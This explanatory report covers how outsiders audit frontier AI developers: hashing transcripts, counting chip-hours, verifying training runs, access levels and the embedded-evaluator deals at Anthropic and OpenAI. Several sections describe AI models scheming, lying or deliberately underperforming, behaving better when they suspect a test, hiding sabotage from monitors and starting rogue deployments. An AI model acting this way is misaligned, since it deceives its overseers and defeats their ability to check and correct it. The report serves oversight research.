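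Fingerprints can also protect confidentiality by letting the developer prove later that one transcript belonged to a set without revealing the others. The developer hashes each transcript separately, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one string remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. For 10,000 transcripts it takes 14 rounds, and the proof requires only the transcript in question and at most 14 other hashes. The developer should add a secret random number to each transcript before hashing it, since an outsider could otherwise guess the contents of a short one and check the guess against its hash. *Right to History* (2026) notes that public logs of this type already protect billions of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

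An auditor with such a tree can choose transcripts at random and demand the originals. If a fraction p of the records is false and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting in 0.1% of records, however many records there were.

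Random checks are much worse at finding rare events. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts found three break-ins. If each break-in had appeared in only one transcript, a random sample of 3,200 would have had only about a 7% chance of including at least one.

### Counting chip-hours

An auditor needs evidence from outside the log to detect a missing record. Computing use is a good candidate, because every training run, test and internal session occupies AI chips for some time. This use can be measured in chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour), which Baker and colleagues describe as the industry's standard billing metric. An auditor can then compare the total chip-hours with the work recorded in the developer's logs. This method is called compute accounting.

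Suppose a cloud provider bills a developer for 1,000,000 chip-hours in one quarter, and the auditor can match 940,000 of them to logged runs. The other 60,000, or 6%, are unexplained. Some may come from jobs that crashed, or from chips the developer rented and left idle. The auditor can ask for an explanation and, if it is poor, look more closely at particular teams or machines.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets out the argument a data centre operator would then make, that too little unverified computing remains for a violation. Here, the unexplained 60,000 chip-hours would keep 83 chips busy for a month. Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would need 2.88 million chip-hours, 48 times the unexplained amount. The auditor can therefore rule out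 a secret training run of that size on these chips, though not on chips it doesn't know about.

Compute accounting is a good way to find a missing model, but it can't rule out secret tests. If a test session takes eight chips for half an hour, 60,000 chip-hours is enough for 15,000 sessions. The 200 transcripts that the developer deleted before March would account for only 800 chip-hours, less than 0.1% of the compute bill, which is too little to detect reliably.

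Employees may be better at spotting what a company has left out of its records. Brundage and colleagues recommend rewarding whistleblowers who report important omissions. Baker and colleagues suggest asking employees in private to check what the company has declared about their work. An engineer who ran tests that the company later deleted from its records would know that the records were incomplete. This approach fails if everyone involved stays loyal to the company, or if the company has divided the work so that few people know enough to notice an omission.

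The 940,000 matched chip-hours need checking too, because a developer could hide one job inside another by overstating how long the logged job took. Baker and colleagues propose crediting a run only with the time it should have needed:

chip-hours accounted for = operations in the declared run ÷ (maximum operations per chip-hour × achievable efficiency)

Efficiency here is the share of a chip's theoretical maximum that goes into useful work, and training runs commonly reach about 50%. Suppose a developer logs 100,000 chip-hours for a run that would need 60,000 at that efficiency. The auditor accepts 60,000 and adds the other 40,000 to the unexplained total, which rises from 60,000 to 100,000. But the auditor couldn't tell from this whether the developer had hidden a second job or had clumsy code that reached only 30% efficiency.

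A cloud provider's bill at least comes from another company. A developer that owns its data centres has no such bill, so the auditor would need meters. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Finer measurements may do better. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded the pattern of current during permitted work. A detector then flagged any current that didn't fit that pattern. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the trial, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

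This is impressive for a method that needs no access to the developer's software, but the trial used one chip and a small model. At the same rate per chip, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The detector also depends on reference recordings that nobody has tampered with, because they set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings, the detector missed one form of disguised training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

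### Checking what a model learned from

Even if the chip-hours add up, the developer may have misdescribed a run. It might have trained on the test questions, which would make the scores meaningless. Early work on this problem was largely about what would be possible in principle. In 2023, Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that inspectors could match them to a declared run. Later that year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud described how a verifier might check the training data, partly by using a model's tendency to remember recent examples unusually well for a short time.

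Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that the memory test is bad at detecting additions, because a model can show the expected traces of all the declared data even if the developer has added undeclared data. Cryptographic methods that prove every step of training were too slow for large models.

Recent methods record every step with little overhead and recheck only a few. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer divides a training run into short segments. For each segment, it saves the model at the start, a list of the data used and the weights at the end. It submits a fingerprint of these records after each pass through the data. A verifier then reruns randomly chosen segments from the saved starting points. If the records are honest, each rerun produces the same weights, apart from small rounding differences. The developer keeps the records of the chosen segments and deletes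 the others, which saves a great deal of storage.

Liu and Sharma's program records a fingerprint of the model's weights at every update. It condenses the weights in a way that makes it hard to cheat by altering only a few of them, then hashes the result and adds the hash to a chain. It also replays occasional updates to check that they followed the declared procedure. A verifier can use the finished chain to find out whether a particular test question was in the training data, without seeing how the developer trained the model. With a model of about two billion weights, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

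This overhead is low enough for an academic laboratory, and perhaps for a company, although it could stretch a 100-day training run to 119 days. Liu and Sharma tested no model with more than two billion parameters. The fast version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on its own machines, which is a strong assumption for a company with expert engineers and physical control of the hardware. A certificate for one run is no evidence that there wasn't a second, so the auditor still has to count chip-hours.

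### The case against making more copies

Each extra copy of a model's weights protects against loss but is also another chance of theft, and a thief can run a stolen model without the developer's filters. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers a model called LLaMA, and the complete weights appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues cite this leak and rate the risk of theft as high when an assessor can read a model's weights. Google supported their project, and developers have an interest in restrictive access rules. Hurel and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the threats they list are hypothetical, but the LLaMA leak shows that the theft of weights is a real risk.

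Assessors can usually avoid the problem by examining the weights where they are stored. Hurel and colleagues recommend secure environments that log each session and prevent anyone from exporting files. The assessor could take away a hash of the weights and use it a year later to confirm that the developer had kept the same version. Test results, such as transcripts of bioweapons tests, also need care, since Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for them as well.

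User data raises a different objection, because people who confide in a chatbot haven't agreed to let an auditor or a government keep what they wrote. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a way to check such data without copying it. Devices on the cables into and out of a data centre would hash all the traffic, and the verifier would receive only the hashes while the developer kept the text. If the verifier challenged a record, the developer would send it to a secure facility for automated checks, and the verifier would not see it. Nobody has built the system yet, and it wouldn't directly catch work whose results never left the data centre. It would also require the developer to store everything it might later have to produce.

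Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds around 0.01% to the cost of processing it, so cost is no obstacle. To protect privacy, they suggest keeping the data for perhaps only a few days if nothing looks wrong, or letting the verifier choose a random sample from the hashes and storing only that sample.

Deleting records quickly would limit the damage from a leak, but it would also destroy evidence of problems that take months to notice, such as Anthropic's filter failure and its overlooked fourth break-in. The records in those cases came from contractors and tests, which involve much less private information than customers' conversations. It would make sense to keep records of tests and internal use for years, and to delete most customer conversations quickly unless an alert or complaint justifies keeping them.

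## What outsiders are allowed to see, and what they can conclude from it

A developer could keep all of these records and never show them to anyone. The conclusions an outsider can draw about a model depend on which records the developer shares, and on whether it also lets the outsider test unreleased models and question the people who build them.

### Five kinds of access

The most basic kind of access lets assessors give a model questions or tasks and watch what it does, without seeing its inner workings. Engineers call this black-box access. Any subscriber has some of it, but a developer can also give assessors unreleased models, several saved versions of one model, or the option of switching off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Black-box tests are good at proving that a model can do something, such as break into a test network, but if the model fails, the tester may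 not have tried hard enough.

Many advanced models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. An assessor who reads it can sometimes learn why a model acted as it did. For example, it may show whether an agent deleted a file by accident or to hide a mistake, which the deletion alone would not reveal. METR had access to the raw chains of thought of the developers' most capable internal models for its exercise in February and March 2026. This evidence has limits. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes a 2025 experiment in which models sometimes correctly cited the rules against covert action in their reasoning and broke them anyway. The models also used odd terms that were hard to decipher.

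An assessor can also look inside the model. Hurel and colleagues call a limited view "grey-box" access. It might include activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. Researchers can search these for patterns that tend to appear when a model classifies a situation as a test, even if its output doesn't mention this. White-box access covers the weights, the architecture (the model's basic design), the training data and the development documents. An assessor who has the weights can retrain a copy of the model to stop refusing requests, and then test what a thief could do with it. But methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect, and nobody can read its intentions directly from them.

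Even complete access to a model reveals little about how the company behaves, so assessors also need documents and conversations with employees. Interviews can bring out what people didn't think was worth writing down, including where to look next. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said of employees, "They tell you what you're missing." When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, the company supplied existing internal materials without redactions, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees.

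An assessor would need nearly every kind of access to check the claim "our models have not tried to work against us during internal use". Besides staged tests and logs of real sessions, they would need incident files to see how staff classified suspicious cases, and employees who could tell them if any team's sessions were not logged.

### Four levels of assurance

Few assessors get all five kinds of access, so readers need a way to tell a thorough audit from a quick one. Brundage and colleagues designed four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose.

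| Level | Length of audit | What the auditor can check | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible (estimate of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | How several versions of one system behave, with filters on or off | Most of what the company says about its training, practices and other systems | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of logs and training data, past incidents, release decisions, and a sample of the company's own tests | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
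| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, including all model weights and training data | That the company has not arranged a sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this plus the hardware, with short-notice inspections and several separate audit teams | Very little | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The auditor would find a model that writes working attack code under standard tests, or a glaring mismatch between the company's policy and its paperwork, but not a second model that the company had failed to mention. The auditor's conclusion also goes out of date quickly, because the developer may change the system a week later.

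At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats some of the company's tests, which can show whether the company ran them as described and whether it published only the flattering results. It checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using. It also interviews staff from several departments, who may describe a release process different from the written one.

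Brundage and colleagues say that audits at the two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, can catch mistakes and negligence but will probably miss deliberate deception. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies, so even their near-term goal depends on the company being basically honest. That limitation matters less for failures like Anthropic's inactive bioweapon filter and its overlooked break-in, which look like carelessness and which an AAL-2 audit should find. Such an audit would help much less in settling California's accusation that OpenAI withheld information about its incidents.

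Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was technically or organisationally feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote, and their projected dates for both depended on large investments beginning soon. Even an AAL-3 audit would not satisfy someone who thought the company would exploit every chance to deceive its auditors, but AAL-4 is meant to. Inspectors would take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and whistleblowers could earn bounties for reporting hidden computing. The aim is "treaty-grade" confirmation, strong enough for an agreement that rival states might sign.

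### What 3,000 clean tests prove

More access lets an assessor run more tests, but testing has a limit that no amount of goodwill removes. Suppose an assessor gives a model 3,000 opportunities to sabotage its work, and it takes none of them. It might still do so occasionally. If it sabotaged one run in 1,000 on average, the chance of seeing no sabotage in 3,000 independent trials would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. At any higher rate the chance would be smaller. The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For n trials without a failure, the upper limit is

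1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 acts of sabotage across 10 million real runs. The tests give no reason to expect that many, and there may be none, but they cannot rule it out. To lower the limit to one expected failure in 10 million runs, the assessor would need about 30 million clean trials, three times the number of real runs.

Real tests usually support a weaker conclusion than this. Testers often repeat the same scenario, so their trials are not fully independent. If the 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the scenario largely determines whether the model misbehaves, the test is closer to 30 independent trials. The limit then rises from 0.1% to nearly 10%. Graders can also miss sabotage, and if they overlook half the cases, the limit doubles.

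The calculation fails altogether if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, looked for scheming, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. They trained models to avoid covert actions such as lying or deliberately underperforming. The Decoder reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. But the models often speculated in their reasoning that they were being tested, and the training had made them do so more explicitly. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these thoughts and decreased when they added them. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models thinking they were being tested.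 These models are now old, but the experiment is valuable because the researchers changed the models' awareness of testing directly, rather than only observing that it correlated with better behaviour.

Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. Then only 300 of the 3,000 trials are evidence of how it ordinarily behaves, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises to about 1%, or 100,000 failures in 10 million runs. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence about its behaviour in real use, however many the assessor runs.

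Records of real use largely avoid this problem, and they can cover every run. Suppose a program searches the logs of all 10 million runs, catches 80% of failures and misses the others at random. If there were two failures, it would miss both only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). So if the search finds nothing, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that there was at most one failure, rather than at most 10,000.

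Searches rarely miss things at random. A model that disguises its sabotage well enough to escape detection once may escape it every time, and a program can't search transcripts that nobody gave it. An assessor can plant known failures in the logs to estimate what share the program catches, but only for kinds of failure that somebody has thought of. Such a search also requires the developer to give outsiders access to its internal logs, which they seldom had before developers began inviting them to work inside the company.

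### The September pledges and the terms that followed

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in improving its models. The first step of his plan was to embed outside evaluators in the company, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. In response, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged to do the same and promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

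Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days later, says that embedded evaluators could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and speak directly to employees. They could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, which no test of a model can establish. Anthropic added that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

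The companies therefore had to negotiate the terms with the people who would assess them. CNA carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought significant control over what the reviewers could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak, and that Anthropic later became more open. On 14 October METR published its own proposal, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

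Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture are off limits. METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

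METR is the only organisation on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators on the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report on those terms, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. Evaluators on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. A reader who learns only that "independent experts" reviewed a model therefore needs to know their tier, because Anthropic could stop evaluators on the lowest tier from publishing an unfavourable review.

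On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to test four claims, which thezvi quotes from OpenAI's announcement. The first, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, is almost word for word the claim this report has followed from the start. The others are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI will provide relevant code and data, share results from training runs with any available reasoning, and let the researchers query models at intermediate stages of training. The access covers only agreed claims,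 models and periods.

METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts. METR can study saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and it chooses what to investigate within those limits. METR and OpenAI also intend to assess OpenAI's monitoring more broadly, but had not settled the scope of that assessment.

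Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing how good OpenAI's alignment tests are. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, will help monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Goodfire's role is closer to expert help than to an audit, and thezvi compares it to contract work.

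The differences between the two companies are easiest to see side by side.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Under way since October 2026 | Apollo Research: four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December, with about eight more planned for 2027 |
| Choice of people | Anthropic chose METR, which has six staff there | OpenAI chose all four organisations and must approve each member of Transluce's team |
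| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Apollo Research may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others |
| Using what staff say | METR can publish its findings, subject to redactions | Apollo Research needs a formal attestation from OpenAI or independent proof |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, fixed in advance; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; assessors can explain how this affected their conclusions |
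| Unreleased models | Tools comparable to those of internal risk assessors | Selected access; Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Disputes | METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified | Transluce can appeal to executives and to a board committee |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about how disagreements will be handled. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusal affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, so it will be able to read about things that the public, including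 customers and legislators, cannot, such as the internal-only model.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitoring system was off for a week in September. Under the attestation rule, Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitoring logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and faulty memories. But employees are most valuable to an assessor when they know about something the company did not record, which is also when independent proof will be hardest to find.

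Boise State Public Radio reports that Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but is not on the approved list. This gives an employee who wants to report a problem quietly good reason not to approach Apollo.

By Brundage and colleagues' criteria, METR's position at Anthropic goes well beyond AAL-1. It has some features of AAL-3, such as a continuing presence and fairly free conversation with staff, but AAL-3 also requires white-box access to every model, and Anthropic withholds the architecture. Transluce's pilot is harder to place because it is as short as an AAL-1 audit but includes internal documents and training transcripts that normally belong to AAL-2.

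### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Many AI safety researchers said it did not. Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where employees discuss their work, and that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. thezvi added that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of the investigation and could give each assessor different terms.

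OpenAI defended the quality of the access. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing those that mattered most for assessing key safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told the US broadcaster NPR that no standards existed for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. The company also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

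Neither reply describes the assessors as having an employee's access, and Transluce says its own access is "not comparable". The title of Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also presents the pilot as a step towards embedded evaluations. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than METR had proposed. METR had written in October that independent researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. On this evidence, OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise by early December, though it may still do so if the second phase is as broad as the assessors hope. OpenAI has linked the pilots to the White House accord, which sets a lower standard.

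The narrower terms have some advantages. An assessor with a precise claim and a fixed set of evidence is more likely to produce a definite answer, and METR may learn more from one enormous training run than from months of browsing. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold information or demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI helps decide which questions the assessors ask. If the worst problem lies in a smaller training run, or in the way managers treat warnings, none of these four projects is designed to find it.

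### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with assessors, it dismissed three people who worked on AI safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. According to people familiar with the matter, cited by the Wall Street Journal and quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. After the three published a letter to the company's board and safety committees, OpenAI issued a longer statement on 9 October, reproduced in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety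 researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. In it, OpenAI said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing them, or any other employee, for raising safety concerns, and said it would stay forgiving of good-faith mistakes.

Korbak gave a different account, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which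 he denied. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter states that he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the three researchers broke a clear rule, broke a vague one or annoyed their managers. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it may have legal reasons for not discussing individuals. But even justified dismissals could limit what outside assessors learn. Employees who talk to an embedded assessor have to judge what is confidential. If the company's main contact with METR can lose his job over how he talked to METR, with no public explanation of what he did wrong, cautious colleagues will probably say less than the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing the rule the researchers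 broke, even without describing what they did.

The three researchers later also criticised the November agreements. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni recalled that in the week he left, assessors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although Altman had already publicly promised far more. The researchers have a grievance against the company, but they had first-hand knowledge of its dealings with assessors, and the published terms support their main point.

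### Why developers hold information back

Developers have two main reasons for limiting access: to protect trade secrets and to prevent theft or misuse.

Assessors often work for several competing companies, so an engineer at Anthropic might reasonably worry that METR staff could pass on what they learn to OpenAI. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture for this reason, though it generally tries to share such details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. METR has also separated the six embedded staff from the rest of the organisation, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

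A trade secret can also be evidence of risk. If a developer adopts a design in which the model reasons more in numbers and less in words, rivals would like to know, but so would anyone relying on the chain of thought to detect sabotage. In a separate review of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, METR saw the company's internal data but could not publish its more detailed estimates because of redactions, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and might give competitors "a road map" for going faster. The second argument has some force even for people who don't care about Anthropic's profits, since faster progress elsewhere could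 make everyone less safe. But it also favours the company's commercial interests, which is a good reason to let someone else decide what to redact.

Security is easier to assess because different kinds of access create different dangers. In the report by Hurel and colleagues, a task force that drew on 39 experts identified seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, evasion of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. The task force rated the severity of each risk for six types of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure.

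Matching protections to risks lets a developer deal with a particular danger without refusing access altogether. An assessor who can only send queries cannot copy the weights, but might collect enough answers to train an imitation or find a way around the safeguards. An assessor who can change training data could manipulate the model. An interview carries neither danger, though the assessor could still repeat a secret. Hurel and colleagues therefore assign technical, procedural and contractual protections to each risk, and specify whether the developer, the assessor or both should be responsible for them.

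One of their principles is least privilege, which means giving people only the access their task requires. This works well for a defined test, such as measuring whether a model can help to make a weapon, because the developer can list in advance what the assessor needs. It works badly for an investigation into what the company has missed, because nobody knows beforehand which files will matter. Brundage and colleagues would therefore give an AAL-3 auditor authority to examine any area of concern.

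The risk of theft also can't explain every restriction in the OpenAI agreements. Apollo's staff already work inside OpenAI, where they can see code and training data, so a list of approved employees does little to stop them from stealing a model, although it may prevent secrets from spreading in casual conversation. The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models has a clearer commercial purpose, since it stops competitors from learning what OpenAI will release next. But nobody outside the company can test those models independently. OpenAI could let Transluce publish the results once a model goes on sale, or after a fixed delay if it never does.

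## What outsiders found once they were let in

Despite such restrictions, outsiders have completed several assessments based on non-public evidence. Comparing their conclusions with the developers' own is the most direct test of whether outside judgement adds anything. METR did nearly all of these assessments, so the results also reflect one group's methods and relations with the companies.

| Assessment | Question | Assessors and time | Non-public material |
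|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Does the evidence support the company's conclusion? | Mainly METR, in reviews published from October 2025 to November 2026 | Unredacted reports and, for some reviews, internal data and staff interviews |
| Frontier Risk Report | Could AI agents inside four companies start running without permission? | METR, for the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026 | The companies' most capable models, and information on how they used and monitored AI |
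| Hugging Face investigation | What did OpenAI's agents do, and why? | Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, with six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and conversations with nine researchers |
| Research-acceleration assessment | Is AI speeding up Anthropic's progress? | METR, for about 11 weeks | Test scores of unreleased models and staff interviews |

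### Testing Anthropic's arguments

The narrowest job for an outsider is to read a developer's unredacted case for safety and look for flaws. Anthropic invited METR to do this in 2025, after arguing that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. By sabotage it meant actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with this rating in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but conceded that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had, on the whole, represented its evidence clearly.

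Two months later, METR (2026) judged that the chapter on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used its models. METR thought the survey was poor evidence about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do the whole job, so a company might be advancing twice as fast as before while still needing all of its scientists.

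METR rejected the argument, but its conclusion could still be true. Readers of the published report had little basis for judging, since Anthropic gave them only summaries of the survey, its internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of the underlying evidence during other projects with the company, but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

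METR's review of the August report's research chapter doubted that the models were still below Anthropic's threshold, but it did not appear until 5 November, according to METR's *Updates*. By then Anthropic had finished training two models newer than Model 2, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The review could therefore be sound and still describe models that the company had already surpassed.

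SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the August chapter on chemical and biological weapons, so the public depends on the company for both the evidence and access to the review.

### Measuring the speed of research

METR published its own measurement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on the same day as its November review. The researchers studied internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

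They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and compared how fast the score had risen before and after October 2025. The Indian Express reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though people still directed the research.

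Anthropic's system card for a recent Haiku model had put the figure at about 1.7, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That is well within METR's interval, so METR largely confirmed the company's estimate. But METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi notes that anyone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

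The gap between 1.7 and 1.9 matters mainly because Anthropic's research threshold is two. METR's best estimate is just below two, but its interval extends well above. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised that the company would publish its own analysis. The two sides disagreed very little about the data and more about whether an uncertain estimate should count as above or below the threshold, which can matter more for a safety framework.

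The employees' estimates were much higher. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR got these figures from interviews and informal Slack polls, which have some of the weaknesses it had criticised in Anthropic's survey. Even if the employees were right, overall progress could speed up by much less. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and did not affect the other half, the whole would take about 0.54 of the original time (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12), so it would be done only about 1.8 times as fast.

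Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Zvi reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR said the public version also omits some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. METR's team had some disagreements about the results, according to NDTV, and readers can't judge who was right without the data. They now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, though METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

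### Rogue deployments at four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR chose the question itself rather than starting from a developer's argument. It asked whether the companies' internal agents could start rogue deployments, and divided that question into means, motive and opportunity.

METR assessed the agents' capabilities using six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and information from the companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

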